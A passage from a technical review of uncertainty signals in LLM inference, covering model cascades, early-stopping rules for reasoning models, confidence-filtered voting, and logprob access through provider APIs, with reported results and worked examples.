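The formula also assumes that escalated questions need no more compute than the rest. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found that cascades escalating half of all questions took 1% to 32% less time than the large model alone. They note that the saving can almost vanish when the cascade escalates unusually long inputs.

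A cascade that uses semantic entropy also needs several small-model answers to every question, including the ones it doesn't escalate. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows that a cascade that samples k answers per question and escalates a fraction r of questions is cheaper than always using the large model only if one large-model answer costs more than k / (1 − r) small-model answers. With ten samples and 30% of questions escalated, a large-model answer has to cost over 14 times as much as a small-model answer.

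### UCCI step by step

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) describes a complete method for setting up a cascade and tests it on 75,000 search queries from a photo management system. The models had to extract up to six details from each query, such as the lens and aperture. The small model has 4 billion parameters and the large one has 12 billion. The large model took 3.02 times as long per query, so Kotte counted each query sent to it as 3.02 small-model queries.

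1. The small model answers with greedy decoding. The system averages the top-two margin over the T tokens of the answer and subtracts the average from 1: u = 1 − (1/T) Σ (p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎).
2. Isotonic regression, fitted on 22,500 labelled queries, converts u into the probability that the answer contains an error.
3. On another 15,000 queries that both models have answered, the system tries different thresholds and keeps the cheapest one that meets an accuracy target.
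4. In use, the cascade escalates a query if its error probability is above the threshold.

For example, a four-token answer with margins of 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.97 has an average margin of 0.80, so u is 0.20. If 35% of the labelled answers with a similar u were wrong, the error probability is 0.35, and a system with a threshold of 0.25 would escalate the query.

On the remaining 37,500 queries, the small model had an F₁ of 0.847 and the large one 0.932. Kotte set a target F₁ of 0.91 and reports that UCCI met it at an average cost of 2.08, 31% less than the large model's.

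However, Kotte counts only the large model's cost for an escalated query, although the small model has to answer first to produce the margins. The reported costs imply that UCCI escalated about 53% of the queries. The last column of the table shows the savings recalculated with both models' costs included.

| Method | Share escalated | Reported saving | Saving with both models charged |
|---|---|---|---|
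| UCCI | 53% | 31% | 13% |
| Conformal threshold on the margin | 58% | 28% | 8% |
| Threshold tuned on labelled data | 61% | 26% | 6% |
| Threshold on mean token entropy | 65% | 24% | 2% |

The 13% saving may not justify a cascade here. Interpolating between the two models' scores suggests that a service could reach an F₁ of about 0.91 by sending a random 74% of queries straight to the large model and the rest to the small one. That would cost about 2.5 times as much as using the small model alone, compared with 2.6 times for UCCI. If the large model cost ten times as much as the small one, these figures would be about 7.7 for the random split and 6.3 for UCCI, so it would be worth choosing which queries to send to the large model.

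Kotte credits the result mainly to calibration, but isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores. A threshold on the raw margin could therefore escalate almost the same queries as UCCI. UCCI's lead over the entropy threshold probably comes from using the margin. Its lead over the conformal method, which uses the same margin, probably comes from where the threshold was set.

### When calibration changes the choice

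Calibration can change which questions a cascade escalates if the system compares the confidence of two models. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort labelled questions into bins by the small model's confidence. They then escalate new questions that fall in the bins where the large model's average calibrated confidence exceeds the small model's by the most.

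Suppose the small model's average confidence is 0.50 in one bin of queries and 0.70 in another, while the large model's is 0.55 in the first and 0.95 in the second. Hao and colleagues' method would escalate the second bin first, because the large model should add 25 points of accuracy there and only 5 in the first. An ordinary threshold would start with the first bin, where the small model is less confident.

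In tests with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on five datasets covering programming, mathematics, science and general knowledge, calibrated confidence gave higher accuracy than raw confidence whatever share of questions the small model kept. It also beat a router from RouteLLM, a project that trains routers on data about which model's answers people prefer. But the method already needs labelled questions that both models have answered, so an operator could measure the accuracy gap in each bin instead of estimating it from confidence.

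*Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at the large model's overall accuracy and keeps the small model's answer if its calibrated confidence is at least that high. If the large model is right 79% of the time, the small model's calibrated confidence must be at least 79%.

With models of 8 and 26 billion parameters, the system avoided 47% of the calls to the large model on six multiple-choice datasets. The total cost fell by only 6% to 23%, because the small model ran on every question and cost almost a third as much as the large one. But the system was more accurate than the large model alone on five of the six datasets. When it escalates a question, it combines the two models' scores for each option if labelled data show that this corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

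### Errors that the larger model can fix

A threshold based on the large model's overall accuracy assumes that the model does as well on escalated queries as on all queries. This was nearly true in Kotte's test, where the large model's F₁ was 0.928 on escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries. But on harder tasks, both models often fail on the same queries.

Escalating a query improves accuracy only when the small model is wrong and the large one is right. The table shows how often this happened when Pishehvar and colleagues gave 250 GSM8K problems to Gemma-3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters.

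| Small model | Large model | Share of questions | Effect of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 28.4% | none |
| wrong | right | 20.0% | fixes the answer |
| wrong | wrong | 42.8% | none |
| right | wrong | 8.8% | breaks the answer |

A perfect detector of the small model's errors would escalate 62.8% of these questions, and the large model would fix fewer than a third of those escalated. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for detecting the small model's errors but only 0.734 for detecting the errors that the large model fixed. Pishehvar and colleagues attribute the gap to question difficulty. Both models get easy questions right and very hard ones wrong, so escalation is useful for questions of medium difficulty, but the highest uncertainty scores often go to questions that neither model can answer.

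The signal still helped. Escalating the most uncertain 56% of questions gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for a random 56% and 48.4% for the large model alone. With ten samples per question, this cost 39% more than always using the large model. With five, the cascade cost slightly less and was at least as accurate. But 48.4% is very low for a model of this size on school mathematics. The limit of 256 tokens per answer may have cut off some solutions, so the cascade's advantage might not hold in normal use.

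Pishehvar and colleagues also found a case where the signal only seemed to work, because a simple rule did about as well. On made-up arithmetic problems, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. A rule based on the number of digits and operations scored 0.84 and 0.83, without running any model.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for how much a confidence score adds. For a cascade of two models, the accuracy gain over escalating at random, averaged over all escalation rates, is

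a_S(1 − a_S)(AUROC_S − ½) − a_L(1 − a_L)(AUROC_L − ½)

where a_S and a_L are the accuracies of the small and large models. AUROC_S measures how well the small model's confidence predicts whether the small model is right, and AUROC_L measures how well that same confidence predicts whether the large model is right.

For example, a small model might be right 60% of the time and a large one 80% of the time, with an AUROC_S of 0.75. If the small model's confidence is unrelated to the large model's errors, AUROC_L is 0.5 and the gain is 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. If AUROC_L is 0.70, the gain falls to 0.06 − 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A score that mostly measures how hard a query is predicts both models' errors, so it can do well in an error-detection test but add little to a cascade.

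One response is to train a score to predict the difference between the two models' results. Bouchard tried this with a regression on embeddings of the question and answer. It increased the cascade's accuracy gain on four of five benchmarks, compared with training the same kind of score to predict only the current model's errors. But average token entropy, which needs no such training, still did better on two of the five.

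The second model can also introduce errors. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, studied small classifiers that judge how news articles portray a person or organisation. On a Slovenian dataset, 90 of the 216 judgements in the least confident tenth were wrong. Replacing all 216 with a second classifier's judgements corrected 24 errors and introduced 59. Asking Gemma 3 27B to reconsider them corrected 11 and introduced 9. Correcting every error in this group would have raised the F₁ score by 9.14 points, but the best method raised it by 0.90, which could be chance. The larger model isn't always the stronger one, as Gemma did much worse than the original classifier when it worked alone.

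### Token entropy in small models

Cascades depend on the uncertainty of small models, and there is some evidence that the smallest ones show almost none. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on five question sets, mostly multiple-choice. In 32 of 35 model-dataset combinations, the average token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers.

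Mudgal therefore used semantic entropy from five samples and sent the uncertain questions to a larger model. For a 360-million-parameter model paired with Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 15% to 65%. However, these cascades always used more tokens than the small model alone, typically about 640 per question instead of 2 to 120. They didn't help Gemma3-1B, because it gave the same wrong answer in every sample.

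These results are weak evidence for either conclusion. Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions, and the comparison had no baselines that always used the larger model or escalated at random. One model scored 0% on a test with two options per question, which suggests that the grading missed many answers.

The recorded entropies also may not describe the probabilities that the model sampled from. In one example, the token entropy was zero, but five samples gave the answers D, A, B, D and C. If "D" had a probability above 0.999, all five samples would be "D" more than 99% of the time.

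Hossen and colleagues found a usable signal in models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters by reading the probabilities of the answer letters directly. On topic classification, the gap between the two highest probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.705 for detecting errors that a larger model fixed.

The signal is also present in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the average token logprob predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 on MMLU-Pro and 0.72 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. The table shows the accuracy on MMLU-Pro when three small models escalated their least confident answers to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last column is the expected accuracy from escalating the same share at random.

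| Share escalated | Accuracy using logprobs | Accuracy at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% |
| 100% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

Most of the improvement comes simply from using the stronger model more often. Choosing the questions by logprob adds at most 4 points.

### Choosing before the small model answers

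A router chooses a model before the small one answers, which avoids generating answers that the service will throw away but gives the router less information. Nguyen trained one on embeddings of 1,000 labelled MMLU-Pro questions. The router took less than a millisecond per question, while the logprobs were available only after the small model had written an answer, which took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds. On new MMLU-Pro questions, the router's average AUROC was 0.66, close to the logprobs' 0.68. On TriviaQA, the router's AUROC fell to 0.55, compared with 0.78 for the logprobs. The router had learned which MMLU-Pro questions were hard, and that didn't carry over to a different kind of question.

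Using the small model's activations is a compromise, because the model has to read the question but not answer it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a probe to predict from them whether the small model will succeed. Choosing between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B with this probe matched the stronger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost. Like other probes, this one may need new labelled questions when the topics change.

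A service can also combine the two designs. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) describes a system that sends clearly hard questions straight to the strong model and uses a cascade for the rest.

### Adding a third model

Bouchard compared single models, two-model cascades and longer cascades, using eight models, five benchmarks and nine confidence scores. For each budget, Bouchard chose the best models and thresholds on half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. This is stronger evidence for cascades than Kotte's result, because Bouchard's costs include every model that runs.

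Allowing cascades of three, four or five models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. This is partly because a longer cascade has more thresholds to fit, so it can overfit the first half of the questions. But a third model added little even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions.

Better confidence scores would help only if they were specific to each model. Bouchard simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real ones. With the simulated scores, adding a third model gained 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. When the simulated scores also reflected how hard the question was for the other models, the gain disappeared, even though the AUROC was still 0.9.

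### Which tasks and languages lose

Hossen and colleagues compared three kinds of task in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, using small and large models from three families. The table shows the results when the system sent the half of the questions with the lowest confidence to the larger model.

| Task | AUROC for errors the large model fixed | Both models wrong | Gain over random escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
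| Topic classification | 0.705 | 11% to 12% | 2.5 to 5.6 points |
| Reading comprehension | 0.612 | 21% to 28% | 1.4 to 4.7 points |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.510 | 64% to 67% | −1.0 to 1.1 points |

On the knowledge and reasoning questions, the margin was almost useless for choosing which queries to send to a larger model. Even among the most confident fifth of answers, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. The large models could have corrected 15% to 18% of all answers, but these weren't concentrated among the uncertain ones.

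Using one threshold for all four languages also gave them unequal access to the large model. For Qwen3 on reading comprehension, the share of questions escalated differed by 30 percentage points between the most and least escalated languages. English usually had the smallest share, averaging 44% compared with 51% to 53% for the other languages, probably because the small models were more confident in English.

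Hossen and colleagues also tried ranking the questions within each language and escalating the same share from every language. In seven of nine tests, overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with the single threshold. Average accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.5% in English and fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the other languages.

Equal access to the large model therefore slightly widened the accuracy gap between languages. English already had the highest accuracy, and its lead over Urdu grew from 13.2 to 14.9 points. To help the languages with lower accuracy, an operator would do better to measure how many errors the large model fixes in each language, which requires labelled questions in all of them.

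## Can uncertainty tell a reasoning model when to stop?

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, often for thousands of tokens, and the operator pays for all of them. Some of this thinking comes after the model has found the answer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-32B is told that Darrell and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and is asked for Allen's age in ten years. The right answer is 109. The model thought for 1,060 tokens, and the researchers recorded what it would have answered at seven earlier points.

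| Tokens of thinking | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model could have stopped at 512 tokens and used half the compute, but stopping at 256 would have given a wrong answer. An early-stopping rule has to distinguish these two points without access to the right answer.

### Four rules for stopping

Most rules follow the same steps:

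1. The model thinks until it reaches a checkpoint, such as a paragraph break, the word "Wait" or every 128th token.
2. The system scores whether the thinking so far is enough to answer the question.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the system inserts the marker that closes the thinking, and the model writes its final answer. Otherwise the model continues from where it paused.

The rules differ mainly in the second step and in how many tokens it uses.

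*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) presents DEER, a method that prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes a word like "Wait", which often comes before a change of approach. DEER averages the highest token probability at each position of the trial answer and stops the reasoning if the average is above a threshold such as 0.95. For example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.99 average 0.96, so the model would stop. If the middle one were 0.80, the average would be 0.93, and the model would discard the trial answer and keep reasoning.

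Each check uses as many tokens as the trial answer, which is only a few for a number or an option letter. In Dong and colleagues' tests, trial answers averaged 4 to 11 tokens, and asking for one at up to 14 checkpoints added 0.8% to 7.2% to the number of thinking tokens. Checks use more tokens when the trial answer is a program, which can be hundreds of tokens long.

EAT, an entropy rule, needs only one token. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, temporarily close the thinking after each paragraph and compute the entropy of the next token. The rule then updates a running mean M and variance V:

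M ← (1 − α)M + α · entropy

V ← (1 − α)V + α(entropy − M)²

With α = 0.2, the averages mostly reflect the last five or so checks. The model stops thinking when V falls below a threshold, which means the entropy has settled. The entropy doesn't have to be low, so the rule can also end the thinking on a question the model is still unsure about. EAT used 12% to 22% fewer tokens on two mathematics tests without lowering accuracy. A small second model can compute the entropy from the text of the thinking, so the rule can also be used with services that don't return token probabilities.

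CoDE-Stop uses trial answers like DEER's, so each check takes about as many extra tokens, but it also tries to detect reasoning that isn't making progress. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* that most wasted tokens come from such reasoning. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B used an average of about 12,000 tokens when its final answer was right and more than 25,000 when it was wrong.

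The rule counts a checkpoint as unstable if

2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55

where cᵢ is the confidence in the current trial answer and cᵢ₋₁ the confidence in the previous one. The left side is what the next confidence would be if the latest change repeated itself. A fall from 0.70 to 0.60 gives 0.50, which is unstable, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 gives 0.70, which isn't. Each unstable checkpoint adds ln(Tₖ / Tᵢ) + 1 to a degeneration score, where Tᵢ is its position in tokens and Tₖ is the current position, so early instability counts for more. The model stops when either its confidence or its degeneration score is high enough. In the second case the answer will probably be wrong, but it would probably have been wrong after another 10,000 tokens too.

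Once trained, a probe on the model's activations needs no trial answers. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict after each sentence whether the model's current answer matched its final one. With Qwen3-4B, stopping on the probe's signal saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Because the probe is trained to predict agreement with the final answer, whether or not that answer is correct, it will also stop the model early on wrong answers the model would have kept.

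Datta and colleagues report that the answer changed during thinking on only 32% of questions. That average includes questions that asked the model to choose a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. On math problems with numeric answers, it changed about three quarters of the time, even after they filtered out brief changes.

### Ten rules on the same traces

Papers that propose stopping rules usually test them on different models, with different limits and ways of counting tokens. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., November 2026) compared ten rules on five open models and eight benchmarks. Each model answered each question once, thinking for up to 32,768 tokens without being stopped early. The researchers saved this trace and applied all ten rules to it. They counted the tokens used for the thinking, the rules' checks and the final answer.

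The table shows accuracy for two of the models. The mathematics and science scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the code scores are from LiveCodeBench. Dashes mark the rules that need complete trial answers. Nguyen and colleagues left these rules out on code because writing a whole program at every check would take too much compute.

| Rule | What it checks | gpt-oss-20b, maths and science | Qwen3.5-9B, maths and science | gpt-oss-20b, code | Qwen3.5-9B, code |
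|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | – | 82.4% | 82.1% | 51.0% | 53.0% |
| No reasoning | – | 38.1% | 51.3% | 38.5% | 35.6% |
| Statistical Early Exit | uncertainty statistics of the thinking | 82.4% | 84.1% | 51.4% | 53.5% |
| PUMA | redundant steps, then a stable trial answer | 79.9% | 78.4% | – | – |
| DEER | confidence in a trial answer | 77.3% | 74.0% | 52.8% | 44.5% |
| EntroCut | entropy of a trial answer | 77.3% | 74.1% | 47.8% | 38.5% |
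| Answer Convergence | ten matching trial answers in a row | 74.1% | 72.1% | – | – |
| DynaSor | agreement among five trial answers | 70.9% | 59.9% | – | – |
| DTSR-1 | the model's rating of its own thinking | 70.4% | 53.9% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Thought Calibration | probe on activations | 66.1% | 51.9% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| CoDE-Stop | confidence and instability | 60.1% | 59.0% | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| TERMINATOR | classifier on activations | 45.0% | 63.3% | 41.0% | 45.0% |
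| Hindsight oracle | the answer key | 89.4% | 89.1% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Statistical Early Exit was the only rule that consistently kept the accuracy of full reasoning, but it did so by rarely stopping early, so it saved few tokens. DEER and EntroCut saved more tokens but lost about 5 points of accuracy with gpt-oss-20b and 8 with Qwen3.5-9B. Letting several rules vote didn't solve the problem. The best combination reached only 78.2% accuracy with gpt-oss-20b. The two rules that use activations did badly, probably in part because Nguyen and colleagues trained them only on mathematics problems.

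On code, EntroCut's loss with Qwen3.5-9B grew to 14.5 points, and DTSR-1 did slightly worse than not thinking at all. A program usually starts with imports and a function declaration, which the model can write confidently before it has solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues had already raised the limit on trial answers from 20 to 100 tokens for this reason. DEER with gpt-oss-20b was the exception, scoring 1.8 points above full reasoning, but that is a difference of only about 19 of 1,055 problems in a single run.

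Early stopping could also be less accurate than no reasoning at all on the two tests of factual accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B scored 56.9% with full reasoning, 52.4% with none and 46.5% with DEER, which used more tokens than answering directly. But R1-Qwen3-8B scored higher with DEER (56.5%) than with full reasoning (54.0%).

### When more thinking spoils the answer

Stopping early can help partly because a model sometimes abandons a right answer. On a TruthfulQA question, gpt-oss-20b first concluded that options A and B were both correct. It then raised an exception involving trade secrets, dropped A and never returned to it.

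Nguyen and colleagues took cases where a model had answered correctly at one stopping point and measured how often its answers at later points in the same thinking were wrong. For gpt-oss-20b, fewer than 4% of these later answers were wrong on the three mathematics benchmarks, but 13% were wrong on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The highest rate was 21%, for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval.

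These rates overstate the harm, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6 and could have given a different answer at the same point. A second test sampled eight answers at each randomly chosen stopping point. Accuracy fell between an earlier and a later point by an average of 1.2 percentage points more than sampling noise would produce. The effect seems real but small, and stopping too soon caused far more of the rules' errors.

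The written thinking doesn't always show these reversals. In traces where correctness kept changing, the model's stated answer stayed the same in 23 of the 56 reversals examined. A rule that waits for the stated answer to settle may therefore stop when the model would still answer wrongly.

Forcing a model to stop early can have two other side effects. First, the model may continue thinking in its final answer. Qwen3.5-4B often did this, using words such as "wait" or "hmm" after nearly half of the early stops, while gpt-oss-20b hardly ever did. Second, the remaining thinking may justify the answer less well, even when the answer is right. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rated this justification from 10 to 100, and early stopping lowered the average rating for right answers in 63 of 64 comparisons. With DEER and gpt-oss-20b on GPQA-Diamond, the average fell from 85.2 to 66.3. Shorter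 thinking naturally contains less justification, so this matters mostly when someone reads the thinking to check the answer.

### What the oracle can and can't show

The hindsight oracle in the table cuts each trace at twelve fixed lengths, from 512 to 32,768 tokens, and has the model answer at each one. It then uses the answer key to pick the shortest length that gave a correct answer. It reaches 89.4% accuracy with gpt-oss-20b, which looks like evidence that better stopping could save tokens and raise accuracy by 7 points.

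No deployed rule can match the oracle, because the oracle doesn't have to recognise a right answer from the model's behaviour. It also benefits from luck. Suppose a model guesses at random between four options and its guesses at the twelve lengths are independent. Its accuracy is 25%, but the oracle will find at least one right answer 1 − 0.75¹² = 97% of the time. Real answers from one trace are far from independent, so the effect is smaller, but it should be largest on questions with few options. Luck may explain much of the gap between R1-Qwen3-8B's oracle score on the factual tests (73.0%) and its score with full reasoning (54.0%).

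The oracle is still useful for comparing rules, since they are all measured against the same one. Nguyen and colleagues measure a rule's efficiency by dividing the tokens the oracle needs to reach an accuracy target by the tokens the rule needs, then averaging this ratio over a range of targets. Targets that the rule can't reach count as zero. On mathematics and science with gpt-oss-20b, DEER scored 0.381 and Statistical Early Exit 0.191, and no rule scored above 0.468 on any model or group of tasks. But even a rule that stopped exactly when further thinking became pointless would score below 1.

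### Why the original papers report gains

Yang and colleagues' first tests of DEER gave much better results than the audit. DEER shortened thinking by 31% to 43% and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In the conference version, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that it shortened thinking by 19% to 80% on 11 models and still raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0 points. Hosseini and colleagues report that CoDE-Stop used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full reasoning at similar accuracy.

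Some of DEER's early gains probably came from weak baselines. The smallest model scored 5.6% on GPQA-Diamond with full reasoning, though guessing between four options would give 25%. Many of its answers must have been missing or in a format the grader couldn't parse. A rule that makes the model answer in a fixed format can then raise accuracy without improving its reasoning. The test sets were also small, so an improvement of 6.6 points on AIME 2024 is two problems out of 30.

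DEER's results also depend on the model. Its first tests used models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and newer models can be too confident in their trial answers. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), the paper that introduced DTSR, explains that DEER has an extra condition for Qwen3 models: the model must also end its thinking on its own after the trial answer. On MATH-500, confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy of the variants tested, and the extra condition alone did better. The audit's settings for DEER list only a confidence threshold, so the full method may do better on Qwen3.5 than the audit's results show.

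CoDE-Stop's settings differed even more. Hosseini and colleagues adjust the limit on the degeneration score to the average length of the thinking on each benchmark, but the audit used 1.0 for every benchmark. Every unstable checkpoint adds at least 1 to the published score, so with that limit a single dip in confidence would end the thinking. If Nguyen and colleagues computed the score as published, this could explain much of the drop to 60.1%. In that case, the result is weak evidence of how well CoDE-Stop can work, but it does show how badly the method can fail when it isn't tuned for the task.

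### Stopping with a bound on the risk

An operator unsure whether published settings will work can test the stopping rule on labelled questions from the service. Dong and colleagues' method, first released in June 2026, limits the lost-correct risk, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with full reasoning but incorrectly when stopped early.

The method tests settings on the labelled questions from cautious to aggressive, as Saeed and colleagues do for their certified cut-offs, and approves each one until one fails. The operator then uses the approved setting that needs the least compute. With a 5% target and 95% confidence, approval takes at least 59 questions, because a setting with a true risk of 5% would have no losses on 59 questions slightly less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.049). As with conformal guarantees, the bound holds only if later questions come from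 the same source as the labelled ones.

Dong and colleagues compared three kinds of stopping rule. The simplest is a fixed budget, which stops the model after the same number of tokens on every question. The second kind uses one signal, such as confidence or agreement between trial answers. The third is a small classifier that combines eight features of the trial answers and the thinking. The table shows the tokens saved with Qwen3-32B at a 5% target.

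| Benchmark | Fixed budget | Best approved single signal | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.6% | 38.5% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500 | 18.3% | 10.2% | 28.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 33.4% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.7% | 6.1% | 19.2% |

The single signals saved less than the fixed token budget in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and both exceptions are in this table. A signal that is sometimes high for a wrong answer needs a very strict threshold to meet the target, and then it rarely stops the reasoning early. Papers that compare a stopping rule only with full reasoning may therefore credit the signal with savings that a fixed token budget would also achieve.

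The classifier does best when questions need very different amounts of thinking. On MMLU-Pro the fixed budget has another advantage, because full reasoning gets 18% to 41% of the questions wrong, depending on the model, and stopping early on those questions loses no accuracy. Averaged over all 15 combinations, the classifier saved 22.7% and the fixed budget 20.5%. Stopping early still lowers accuracy overall; on mathematics with the Qwen3 models, the classifier's answers were 2.4 to 2.9 points less accurate than full reasoning.

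Dong and colleagues also tried a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations. It saved 14.1% on MATH-500, about the same as a fixed budget and well below the classifier's 25.2%. Its AUROC there was only 0.69, so it was a weaker signal than the trial answers.

Both the fixed budget and the classifier exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 cases when applied to a different benchmark from the one they were approved on. The worst failures came from moving to harder questions. With Qwen3-8B, a fixed budget approved on GSM8K lost 22.6% of the questions on MATH-500. Repeating the approval on questions from the new benchmark brought the average risk back below 5% in every case.

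### Deciding whether to think at all

Many recent models can also answer without thinking, which saves more computation than stopping early. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes the choice of whether to think as a harder version of early stopping, because the system has to decide before there is any thinking to examine.

*Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan et al., 2025) had models answer directly first and think only if their confidence was low. It tested four measures of confidence (perplexity, the top-two margin, P(True) and a confidence stated in words) on seven datasets. For each measure, it used a tenth of the questions to find the threshold that used the fewest tokens while keeping accuracy within 1 point of always thinking. The table shows one of the best measures for each model, with token savings as a share of what the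 model would save by never thinking.

| Model | Measure | Questions that still needed thinking | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | margin | 68% | 13% | −0.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | P(True) | 74% | 19% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | P(True) | 91% | 7% | −0.7 points |

The share of tokens saved is smaller than the share of questions on which the model skips thinking, probably because the questions it can answer directly are ones it would have thought about only briefly. The measures also didn't transfer between models. The margin saved nothing with Qwen3-32B, and P(True) let gpt-oss-20b skip the thinking on less than 5% of questions. An operator would have to test several measures on each new model.

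The savings also depended heavily on the task. On some commonsense and general-knowledge questions, the two larger models could match the accuracy of always thinking with 30% to 50% fewer tokens. On GSM8K there was little to save, because direct answers were usually wrong. Qwen3-8B could have saved the most tokens because its thinking was the longest, but its confidence was the least informative. On about half of all questions, it went on to think even though its direct answer was already right.

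### Dropping weak attempts from a vote

Confidence may be more useful when a model makes many attempts at one question, because the system then only has to compare the attempts with each other. The standard approach is to sample many attempts and take a majority vote. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepConf, which drops the least confident attempts and weights the remaining votes by confidence.

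Its confidence at each token is the average of −ln p over the k most probable candidates:

C = −(1/k) Σⱼ ln pⱼ

C is high when one candidate dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities. With three candidates at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, C is 2.03, and with three equal ones it is 1.10. DeepConf averages C over a sliding window of about 2,000 tokens, because a single uncertain word means little but a long uncertain passage often means that the reasoning has gone wrong.

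To save tokens, the system first generates 16 complete traces and records the lowest window average in each. In the stricter version, it sets a threshold that only the top 10% of these traces (one or two of the 16) would pass. It then cuts off any new trace as soon as its window average falls below the threshold. Sampling ends when the weighted votes agree strongly enough or the budget runs out.

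Fu and colleagues report 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 and up to 84.7% fewer tokens, but in two different modes. They reached 99.9% by generating all 512 traces in full and filtering them afterwards, which saves no tokens. The other mode saves tokens by cutting traces off as the model writes them. Even with an 84.7% reduction from 512 traces, one question still uses as many tokens as about 78 full traces.

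The next table shows the filtering mode, keeping the 10% of traces with the most confident endings. HMMT 2025 is another mathematics competition.

| Model | Test | One trace | Majority of 512 | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

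The gain on AIME 2025 is less than one problem out of 30. DeepSeek-8B gained much more on HMMT, but gpt-oss-120b lost 4 points on the same test. Filtering this strictly leaves about 51 votes, and if the most confident traces share a mistake, voting can't correct it. Keeping 90% of the traces avoided gpt-oss-120b's loss, with a score of 92.9%, but also removed nearly all of DeepSeek-8B's gain.

Later papers have used DeepConf as a baseline. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) tested the filtering mode on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and had to shorten the window to 64 tokens because the solutions were much shorter, so the method can need some tuning. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) saves tokens differently, by having attempts share the first part of the thinking and branch later, which made it substantially faster than sampling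 every trace from the beginning.

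## What does it cost to read these signals in a live service?

Most of the experiments so far used open models, and the researchers could read every number the network computed. A company that uses a model through a provider's API sees only what the API returns, while one that runs its own model can read everything but has to do so while answering many users at once.

### Which models return probabilities

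Access can vary a lot even between one provider's models. OpenAI's interface can return the logprob of each token in an answer, plus those of up to 20 of the most probable alternatives at each position. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user gives a working request for all 20 from GPT-4.1 nano, an older small model.

Newer OpenAI models restrict access to logprobs more. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the logprob settings from a request unless the model's reasoning effort is "none", which makes it answer without thinking first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that option. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide, don't have it, so they return no logprobs.

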